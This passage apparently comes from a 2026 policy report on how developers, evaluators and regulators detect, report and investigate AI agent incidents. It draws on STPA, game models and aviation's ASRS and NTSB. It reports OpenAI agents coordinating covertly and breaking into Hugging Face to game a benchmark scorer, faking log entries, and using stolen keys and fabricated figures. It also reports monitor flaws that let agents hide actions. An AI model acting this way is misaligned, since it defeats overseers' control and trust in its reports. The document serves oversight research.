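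About 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They broke into Hugging Face more to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked than to steal answers. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get the scorer to pass their work anyway. OpenAI's figures support this, since its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If agents were trying to fool the scorer, hiding the answers better would not help much. Removing broken tasks, or letting agents report that a task is impossible, might help more.

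The investigators also found that about 7% of the records contained false entries, which agents created while testing ways to make it look as if they had run a different command. The cases they found were small and obvious, and were meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. But a company that monitors its agents by reading such records needs to know that agents can falsify them.

One feedback loop worked well during the investigation. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set of records. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that the new set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

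The investigation covered only some of the relevant questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had proposed in July what a full investigation of such incidents should cover. OpenAI agreed to part of that proposal.

| What METR proposed to examine | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Which models took part and how they reasoned | Yes |
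| Whether agents hid their actions or worked together | Yes |
| Whether agents would have done something worse | No |
| How training produced the behaviour | No |
| The models themselves, by running them | Only GPT-5.6 Sol; OpenAI had locked away the main model, from its own researchers too |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. Neither start date covers what staff saw in May. The alert of 27 June fell within the formal period, but how OpenAI's staff responded to it was not among the seven agreed questions. So nobody outside the company has independently examined why the earlier warnings failed to stop the tests, which is the question that matters most for the feedback loop. GovAI likewise concluded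 that the narrow scope of such voluntary investigations had left important questions open.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the tone is probably somewhat gentler than it would be from an investigator who did not need an invitation. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted to the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted access like that of the American board that investigates air accidents.

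Many records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, even though about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The model made mistakes and sometimes described malicious actions too charitably. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had.

None of the seven questions asked what OpenAI should change, so there is no simple count of recommendations it adopted. OpenAI says the investigation informed its own analysis, and some of its plans match the findings. For example, it is writing rules that require staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents and specifying who may stop a test. But OpenAI was running its own investigation with the security company CrowdStrike and could have reached the same conclusions without METR and Redwood. METR and Redwood's investigators did not see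 OpenAI's report before publication or assess its plans.

### Repairs that nobody outside has checked

A separate METR and Redwood review did produce findings that OpenAI could fix one by one. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, with access to internal code, documents and staff. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and use all of their user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the patches when they published a summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

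This loop got further than most. The findings reached people who could act on them, and OpenAI says they did. Only the last step is missing, and it matters even though OpenAI has every reason to want its monitors to work. OpenAI had the same reason to want Artifactory secure in July, and agents still got through the rebuilt version within days.

The public also knows less about this review than about the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while outsiders got a broad summary. This time, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of how to hide from a monitor could help an attacker or end up in a future model's training data. Keeping those details secret does not prevent the evaluators from returning to test the patches and publishing only whether they worked.

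GovAI wants reporting rules to require developers to plan their repairs, and wants someone to check that the developers carry them out. The two researchers who found these flaws could do much of that checking quickly, because they already know how to reproduce the flaws. They should also look for new ways around the monitors, since repeating the old attack would have made the July repair look like a success.

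## Methods for analysing how the bodies interact

In most of the cases so far, people discovered a missing connection between two bodies only after something had gone wrong. Analysts can look for missing connections earlier by mapping who gives orders to whom and what information comes back, working out what each body has reason to do, or recording what people do in an exercise or a real incident.

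### Control-structure analysis

Safety engineers used to look mainly for parts that might break, but some accidents happen when every part works as specified. In one such accident, the computer controlling a chemical reactor was programmed to sound an alarm and leave every setting alone if a fault occurred. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer was only starting to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

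Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to explain accidents. It treats safety as a problem of control, so broken parts are only one of many possible causes. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses those assumptions to look for ways accidents could happen, and the related method CAST examines past accidents.

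The basic unit in all of these methods is a loop. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to something below it, gets feedback, and chooses its next command based on what it believes is happening. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, setting off the touchdown signal. The computer therefore registered a landing and switched off the thruster in mid-air. A regulator that wrongly believes an evaluator has tested a model is in a similar position.

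STPA has four steps:

1. List the *losses* that people want to prevent, the *hazards* (states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions) and the constraints that would rule those hazards out.
2. Draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up.
3. For each command, look for ways in which giving it, or failing to give it, could create a hazard.
4. Work out why that might happen, and change the design.

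Suppose a regulator supervises a developer, and the developer hires an evaluator to test how well a model can hack. The evaluator supplies a simulated network for the test. The Irregular incidents involved a similar arrangement.

The main loss would be damage to somebody else's computers. The hazard is that the model can act on systems outside the test network. The first constraint is that the model must not be able to act on those systems. The second is that, if the first fails, somebody must notice and stop the model before it does damage. The *STPA Handbook* advises against naming causes at this stage. If the analysts wrote "someone left a connection open" as the hazard, they might never think of a stolen password or a flaw in a proxy server.

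The second step would normally produce a diagram, but a table can hold the same information.

| Body | Commands it can give | Feedback it gets | What it needs to be right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Set up the network; start or stop a run | Live network traffic, if anyone monitors it; logs afterwards | The network is sealed |
| Developer | Approve the test; withdraw the model | Results a few days later | The evaluator has checked the seal |
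| Regulator | Demand information from the developer; order changes; impose fines | An incident report, days later | The developer knows what its model did |
| Outside organisation that the model attacks | Block the intruder on its own systems | Its own logs | The intruder is part of somebody's test |

According to the *STPA Handbook*, drawing the structure can be enough to make some flaws "painfully obvious", such as feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it. The outside organisation is in this position, because it may see the attack first but has no connection to anybody who can stop the test. The developer can withdraw the model but finds out too late that it should.

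For the third step, lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways a command can be unsafe. Here they are for the two most important commands in the example.

| Problem | Confirming that the network is sealed | Stopping the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | Each company leaves it to the other | The person watching has no authority to stop it |
| Someone gives an unsafe command | Someone confirms it from design documents that are wrong | The stop erases the logs needed to find the victims |
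| The command comes too early or too late | An engineer changes the network after the check | The model has already broken in somewhere |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | One confirmation covers a month of tests | Staff restart the test before finding the cause |

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes. Each company might leave the check to the other because of how it reads the other's words. The contract provides for an "isolated environment", which the developer might take to mean a tested one. The developer tells the model in its prompt that it has no internet access, which the evaluator might take as a description of the set-up. Each company's evidence would then be only the other's assumption. The companies could require a named person to try the connection from inside the environment before each run, and not start the run until both have the result. That would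 work better than telling staff to be more careful, which would not help much.

How late the stop comes can mostly be calculated from the delays at each step. If the model takes one action every ten seconds, an alert takes five minutes to reach the evaluator's engineer, and the engineer needs another 25 minutes to get the developer's permission, the model takes 180 actions before anybody stops it. Letting the engineer stop the test without permission would reduce that to 30, and an automatic cut-off could reduce it to one or two. If a regulator hears about the incident five days later, that delay is long enough for about 43,000 actions at the same rate.

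Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in what agents do, and the example supports this. Giving the regulator the power to stop tests would barely reduce this hazard. The regulator's most useful order comes before the test and requires the developer to state who checks the network and who may stop the run.

### What published analyses have found

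*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public application of STPA to a frontier developer. It models a typical developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code, with safeguards reconstructed from real companies' public documents. It also uses two related methods, one of which checks whether a written plan for running an organisation is complete.

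That check found four tasks that the documents describe but assign to no one: maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, pausing or restricting the agent, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could expand the agent's use before an audit, but no one who could reduce it. The study notes that companies may have assigned these tasks internally without publishing this. OpenAI's decision to specify who may stop a test, made after the Hugging Face attack, suggests that it had not assigned that authority clearly enough before.

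The STPA part found that an order to shut down the agent could come too late because approval was slow or because the warning was stuck in a queue. The third method, FRAM, looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. It suggested that a developer's safeguards may all weaken together, because the same pressure to be productive leads staff to grant exceptions, switch off alerts that never caught anything, and review more code in the same hours. If this happens in practice, the share of mistakes that several checks have in common would grow over time without anybody deciding that it should. The redundancy arithmetic treated that share as fixed.

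However, the analysis covers only the developer's own organisation, leaving out evaluators and regulators. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts to help safety staff find AI-related causes in each part of a control loop, and tried them on an imaginary intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. They acknowledge that their work does not yet fully cover systems with no single controller, such as AI oversight. The approach can accommodate such systems, since Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) lists coordination among controllers as a separate class of accident cause.

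*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to including several bodies, though it studies a much simpler tool, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The city describes the software in a public register of algorithms. Eight people from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups mapped how the system worked and who oversaw it, and the researchers used the maps for an STPA. The analysis revealed hazards that the researchers could not have seen from the register alone, including people being unable to contest wrong decisions. The group was small, and software that applies written welfare rules is very different from a frontier model. But the result is a reason for caution about any analysis based only on published documents, including the one by Carlucci and colleagues.

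STPA also gives no probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because nobody has published data on how often they occur. Two competent teams may draw different structures for the same organisation. Carlucci and colleagues also had a language model suggest possible causes, which may have influenced the ones they considered. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls it an open question whether STAMP works for AI, because engineers often specify AI systems through examples rather than written procedures. This matters most at the bottom of the structure, where the controlled component is a model that may get around the controls, and less higher up, where written contracts and laws set out what each organisation may do.

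### A game model of disclosure

The *STPA Handbook* warns that a line in a control structure does not mean anyone will obey the command or send the feedback. A developer may have a working channel to a regulator and prefer not to use it. A *game model* examines such choices. The analyst lists the parties, their options, what each party knows and how much it values each outcome, then finds the combinations of choices in which no party would want to change its own, given what the others are doing. The volunteer's dilemma is one example, but even a model with a single decision can be useful.

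Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has broken into a stranger's server, and nobody else knows. Reporting the break-in would do the developer 10 units of harm (the numbers are invented) through legal fees, bad publicity and delay. If the developer keeps quiet and somebody exposes the break-in later, the harm will be 30 units. The chance of exposure is 0.2, so the average harm from silence is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, and a developer that considers only the harm to itself will say nothing. It would report only if the chance of exposure were above one in three.

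| Change to the rules | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | Silence |
| Legal protection for companies that report | 5 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | Reporting |
| A second party also knows | 10 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | Reporting |
| A fine of 25 for any break-in that becomes known | 35 | 0.2 × 55 = 11 | Silence |
| A fine of 25 only for hiding a break-in | 10 | 0.2 × 55 = 11 | Reporting |

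The last two rows are relevant to the criminal offence that Australia is considering. The model leaves out the incentive such an offence would give developers to prevent break-ins, so it does not show whether the offence is a good idea. It does suggest that lawmakers should pair the offence with a separate penalty for concealment.

The second party in the table could be an evaluator. If it tells the authorities with probability *s*, independently of the other ways the break-in could become known, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8(1 − *s*). This reaches 0.5 when *s* is 37.5%, but the developer has reason to report once *s* is above about 17%. So an evaluator that is free to speak can change a developer's behaviour even if it rarely speaks. A contract that forbids it to speak makes *s* zero, which returns the developer to the first row of the table.

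Nobody knows the real costs, and real choices are less simple than the model's. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before reporting the Medicare break-in. A company may also behave better than the model predicts because it wants regulators to trust it next time, or worse because the employee who decides will have left before anyone finds out. The calculation also leaves out the server's owner, which is one reason silence can cost the developer least and still be bad for everyone else.

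### The threshold experiments

Other game models concern precautions that work only if many parties take them. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that uncertainty undermines such precautions, and cites experiments on climate change by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg put German students in groups of ten. Each student had 20 chips and could contribute any number of them. Contributing cost €0.10 for each of the first ten chips and €1 for each of the other ten. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students could propose targets and make pledges beforehand, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

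When the students knew that the threshold was 150, most groups reached it. If a group is on course for exactly 150, a student who withholds a €1 chip saves €0.95, after losing the €0.05 return, but makes the €15 loss certain. The students also cooperated when they knew the threshold but not how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. One missing chip then adds only one percentage point to the risk, which costs the student €0.15 on average. Withholding the chip therefore leaves the student €0.80 better off, but the group loses €2 to save €1.

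*Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), by the same economists, varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often avoided the loss when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and almost never when it was wide, and the change between the two was fairly sharp. With the payoffs of the first experiment, the change should come at a range of about 16 chips, because withholding one chip then costs the student about as much as it saves.

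These results support Mengesha's argument only in part. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but the 2012 experiment found this only for the location. Mengesha also attributes the collapse to doubts about what others will do. Such doubts may have contributed, but when the range of possible thresholds is wide, it pays to withhold a €1 chip even if you are sure that everyone else will contribute. This incentive is a problem for Mengesha's suggestion that transparency may be enough to improve coordination considerably without legal commitments, since cooperation collapsed even though the students had told each other their plans. Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry would publish companies' promises and make companies forfeit bonds for breaking them. The bonds address the incentive more directly than publishing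 the promises does.

Transparency could still help more in a crisis than it did in the experiment, which concerns the earlier stage when each party decides how much to spend on prevention. Once an agent has escaped, most of the bodies want to stop it, and often their problem is just not knowing who is doing what.

The comparison may also fail for other reasons. The students were equals who played for small sums, and no authority could force them to pay. Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, and a regulator may be able to compel them. It is also unclear whether AI risks have a single threshold. If they do, a regulator can partly make up for not knowing where it is by setting a clear requirement, such as a set of tests, and reliably penalising any developer that falls short.

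Some recent models include the regulator's choice of whether to do its job, instead of assuming that it will. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues modelled three populations. Users decide whether to trust AI systems, developers decide whether to build safe ones, and regulators decide whether to make an effort. Members of each population tend to copy the choices with the highest payoff. Safe development became common only when regulators had an incentive to regulate well. That incentive could come from governments rewarding effective regulators, or from users trusting AI only when regulators were effective, as long as regulation was not too expensive. Users can only base their trust on regulators' effectiveness if they know how effective regulators are, which is difficult in the United States while CAISI does not publish its assessments. The results come from mathematics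 and simulation, so they identify conditions worth checking rather than facts about actual regulators.

### Exercises and incident timelines

Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", how work is supposed to happen, from "work as done", how it actually happens. Carlucci and colleagues concede that their public sources only gave them work as imagined. Exercises and timelines provide evidence of work as done.

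An exercise tests a particular decision, such as who stops a runaway evaluation. The organisers write a fictional incident and send each participant only the information it would have at each point in the incident. They record when each participant learns something, decides and acts, and compare this record with the official plan. They then fix what went wrong and run the exercise again.

An exercise for the hacking test might go as follows, again with invented details. At 18:10 an outside company notices an intruder and calls the evaluator's public support line, which opens a ticket for the next morning. At 18:40 the evaluator's own monitor alerts an engineer. The written procedure allows her to stop the test, but she thinks she needs the developer's permission, and her contact there is on holiday. She reaches a deputy at 20:05 and stops the run, 85 minutes after the alert. At one action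 every ten seconds, the model has taken 510 more actions. The exercise reveals that the engineer did not know she had the authority to stop the test. The control structure would have shown only that the evaluator had that authority and the information it needed.

Even a very small exercise can be useful. For example, a harmless test message sent to Services Australia's reporting address in the middle of the night would have shown that staff checked the inbox only once a day.

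Large exercises can reveal coordination failures before a disaster happens. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an influenza pandemic exercise with many federal agencies and 12 states. Its after-action report described confusion over which agency was in charge and what each should do. Covid-19 arrived within months, and officials ran into several of the same problems. The exercise was good at finding weaknesses, but officials had little time to fix them and did not fix enough.

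There is less public evidence from AI exercises. CISA held two with AI companies and other agencies in 2024, and in January 2025 it published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can share information voluntarily. Outsiders can learn from such a playbook what participants should do, but not where they got stuck in the exercises, which would be more useful for judging how well the bodies work together.

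Exercises also make participants look more capable than they would be in a real incident. Participants know the exercise is coming, senior staff attend who would normally be unavailable, and stopping a simulated test doesn't delay a product launch. The organisers can also only test the failures they thought of.

A timeline of a real incident avoids these problems. For each body, the analyst records when the information first appeared in its files, when a person there first knew, when someone made a decision and when something changed, with a source for each date. The analyst can arrange these dates by the seven steps from detection to action. The longest interval is a good place to start looking for causes, though a shorter delay may matter more if the harm happened during it. The analyst can then use CAST to add the control structure and examine what each body could have done with the information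 it had.

But timelines exist only for incidents that somebody noticed, and the best ones depend on luck. The Medicare dates, for example, are precise because a senator asked for the emails. A company that writes its own timeline can also choose where to begin it.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend collecting similar evidence without waiting for an incident. Developers would regularly report measures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of current exceptions to access rules, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. The public would see totals, and a designated auditor would see the details in confidence. These figures could show that a safeguard was getting weaker while it still appeared complete on paper.

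### Which method answers which question

The methods answer different questions about the same event. For the runaway test, they are:

| Method | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control-structure analysis | Does anybody have both the authority and the information to stop the test? | Whether that person would want to, and how often the problem occurs |
| Game model | Would stopping the test be in that person's interest? | Whether the assumed costs are realistic, and whether the person knows the rules |
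| Exercise | How long does it take people to stop the test in a given scenario? | What they would do if stopping it were expensive |
| Incident timeline | How long did it take last time, and where was the delay? | What happened in incidents that nobody noticed |

Control-structure analysis is the natural place to start when a new arrangement exists only on paper, because it can be done without past incidents or cost estimates. After an incident, a timeline is usually a better starting point because it narrows down which connections to examine.

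Disagreement between the methods can help explain a failure. If a body has the authority, the information and a good reason to act but still fails in an exercise, the remedy is probably training or a better contact list. If a body acts within minutes in exercises but takes weeks in real incidents, more practice is unlikely to help, and the analyst should look at what the body stood to lose by acting.

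## Reporting channels and independent investigation

People who report a mistake often put themselves at risk, and many never find out whether the report did any good. How the people who set up a reporting channel deal with these two problems largely determines which incidents they hear about.

### Choices in designing a channel

| Choice | Reason for the first option | Reason for the second option |
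|---|---|---|
| Compulsory or voluntary | Companies cannot lawfully leave out their worst incidents | People may describe events that no rule anticipated |
| Confidential or public | Reporters are franker | Outsiders can check whether anybody acted |
| Near misses as well, or only actual harm | Patterns may appear before anyone is hurt | Staff have time to read every report |
| Protection for the reporter, or none | Fear of punishment keeps fewer people silent | Carelessness still has consequences |
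| Few readers or many | Leaks are less likely | A report is more likely to reach someone who can use it |
| Findings go back to contributors, or stay with the operator | Contributors can fix the same fault and have a reason to keep reporting | Attackers learn less |

Fear of liability keeps written reports short, so a compulsory channel is best at collecting facts that are hard to dispute, such as which system an agent entered and when. Engineers are more likely to explain why an incident happened if the readers of that explanation cannot punish them. But voluntary reports come only from people who choose to write them, so they cannot show how common a problem is.

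Aviation has separate channels for the routine exchange of safety knowledge and for formal incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for frontier developers, argues that AI should too, because a system that doesn't distinguish between them may be badly scoped and hard to enforce, and may damage the trust that sharing depends on.

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI has since admitted that it should have sent Australia its preliminary findings on the Medicare break-in instead of waiting until it had finished its investigation.

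### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

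The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975. It soon concluded that crews would say more to an organisation with no power over their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes an event in their own words and puts their name and contact details on a separate strip.
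2. Experienced aviation staff at NASA read the report, normally within a few working days. They pass reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities, because the promise of confidentiality does not cover them.
3. If the report describes a hazard that still exists, NASA alerts whoever can remove it, such as an airport or a manufacturer, without naming the reporter.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask what happened and why.
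5. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the strip with a date stamp, which the reporter can use as proof of having reported.
6. Analysts classify the event and add many of the reports to a public database. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from them.

The date stamp can protect the reporter from an FAA penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the reporter wrote to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the same person in violation during the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the report itself to punish the reporter, except for an accident or a crime.

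People clearly trust the system. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The system's effect on safety is harder to establish. Crashes like the one in Virginia became much rarer, but the FAA also made airlines install ground-warning devices after that accident, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. NASA also cannot order anyone to act on an alert.

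Near-miss records are useful only if somebody has the job of acting on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then counted 15,214 occasions in the records from October 2021 to December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The government had the data before the collision and had kept the helicopter route open.

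### The National Transportation Safety Board

The investigators came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency with no regulatory power. Airlines must notify it immediately of accidents and some serious incidents, and it decides for itself what to investigate.

The NTSB takes charge of the evidence, including the flight recorders, and can subpoena documents and witnesses. It lets the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA send experts to help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. It usually publishes the basic facts after about a month. Its own staff then analyze the evidence without the companies, and the board's members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations, often in public. Courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes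 it easier for companies to cooperate.

The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to answer an NTSB recommendation in writing and must give reasons if it refuses any part. NTSB staff judge whether the answer is acceptable, keep the recommendation open while work continues, and then close it as acceptable or unacceptable. Anyone can look up its status, so an unresolved finding remains visible even after the people who wrote it have left, which was not true of the early warnings at OpenAI.

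By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its more than 15,000 recommendations. This is good evidence that an investigator can change what companies and regulators do without the power to give them orders, but weaker evidence about safety, because the easiest recommendations are the most likely to be adopted. Some hard recommendations took decades to be adopted. The NTSB began recommending automatic braking for trains around 1970. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020.

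### What aviation has that AI lacks

Incident reports are much easier to anonymise in aviation than in AI. An ASRS report without names could come from any of thousands of crews. Only a few developers run large groups of agents on unreleased models, so a useful description of an incident would often identify the company even with its name removed. AI engineers also have no licence that a regulator could suspend, so the FAA's waiver has no direct equivalent for them. The protection would have to go mainly to companies, which have more to conceal than individual engineers do and better legal representation.

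Aviation's evidence is also more standardised. American rules require newer airliners to record at least 88 measurements, whereas AI developers largely choose which logs to keep. Pilots cannot easily alter a flight recorder's data, but METR and Redwood's investigators found that OpenAI's agents had put false entries in some of their own records. An AI flight recorder would have to store its data where agents cannot change it.

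Aircraft stay in service for decades, so a lesson learned from one flight can protect passengers for years. An NTSB-style investigation often takes more than a year, by which time a developer may have replaced the AI model being investigated. AI investigators may have one advantage, since they could put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a crash. But they need permission to run the model, and OpenAI did not let METR and Redwood run the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

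### A proposed exchange among companies

The closest attempt to copy aviation is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed it in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. A developer would have to report an incident even if its model had treated everything as simulated, which was the usual explanation for the Irregular incidents.

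Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate", and describe their repairs within 90 days. If the four days ran from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in by 18 August at the latest, 23 days before it emailed Australia. But that report would have gone to SAFE, and there is no fixed deadline for telling the victim, who needs the information most urgently.

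The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposes that contributors receive reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations based on the reported incidents. Government agencies could take part only as observers without control, so SAFE's role would be closer to NASA's in aviation safety reporting than to the FAA's.

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and compared the software that surrounds an agent to a flight recorder. This mixes up two institutions, because ASRS collects people's own accounts and does not investigate accidents, while the National Transportation Safety Board uses flight recorders to investigate them. SAFE would try to do both jobs, asking members for candid confidential reports and, when appropriate, a public account a few weeks later. Members that expect to publish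 soon may be less frank in their confidential reports.

SAFE also lacks the formal legal protection that makes pilots willing to report to NASA. The alliance is relying instead on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies have less reason to object before they have to file reports. The Linux Foundation names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat as drafters, none of which is among the developers known to have lost control of agents in 2026.

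Members of the Frontier Model Forum already confidentially share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that this has helped them improve their safeguards. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and the exchange gives governments and victims no right to the information.

### OpenAI's reports on misalignment

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour after outside researchers exposed its agents' activity on the German wiki. OpenAI published the rules on 16 September, together with six reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

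Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety staff investigate it, ask whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more work within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. It set no deadline for complex cases. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents would have been a complex case, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* noted. OpenAI could therefore disclose a minor incident, such as a model hiding a mistake in a summary, within days but delay disclosing an attack like this one indefinitely.

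Complex cases do take longer to explain, but OpenAI could still set a deadline for a first notice.

The framework nevertheless covers behaviour that most incident laws would miss. In one of the six cases, a model searched for exposed access keys, used them without authorisation to look for earnings figures, and made the figures up when it could not find them. In another, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The public learned of this 11 months later. The six cases cannot show how often such behaviour occurs because OpenAI selected them, and OpenAI warned readers not to use them that way.

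### The American government's plans

The White House created its Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent false visa applications to the State Department and reported a fictitious murder, the task force said that companies must notify those affected and repair the harm immediately, and that this was "not optional". But it did not specify any penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

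The task force then assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, to design a process for reports to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 17 October Clayton was still saying that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). So the government had told companies that disclosure was compulsory before deciding whether to require it. The task force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make its recommendations.

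Clayton's wish for the government to be seen as "the cop on the beat" is reasonable for a channel that records whom an agent harmed, but a poor fit for one that collects candid explanations. The FAA gave its reporting scheme to NASA to keep such explanations away from the enforcer. The task force's other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue developers (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

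The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October are voluntary but more precise. They define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set. According to Hoefer, an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well, although nobody had hacked the State Department.

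An event is not primarily a control incident if the agent followed instructions that an attacker planted. This definition separates two problems, but staff may not know at first whether someone tricked the agent. A developer that applied the definition strictly could spend weeks finding out before reporting anything, so a first notice should not depend on the answer.

The agencies want developers to preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and to check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. Developers would report voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). NIST also plans a standing group to exchange lessons (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*), which could give contributors something in return.

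In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the NIST document addresses developers and testers, although about half of some 30 disclosed incidents reached outsiders. Mitiga sells security to potential victims, but the objection is fair. According to National Law Review, the NIST practices do recommend channels for incoming reports. But a victim can use one only if it knows whose agent it is dealing with.

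| Arrangement | Is reporting compulsory? | Who would receive reports | Are near misses included? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
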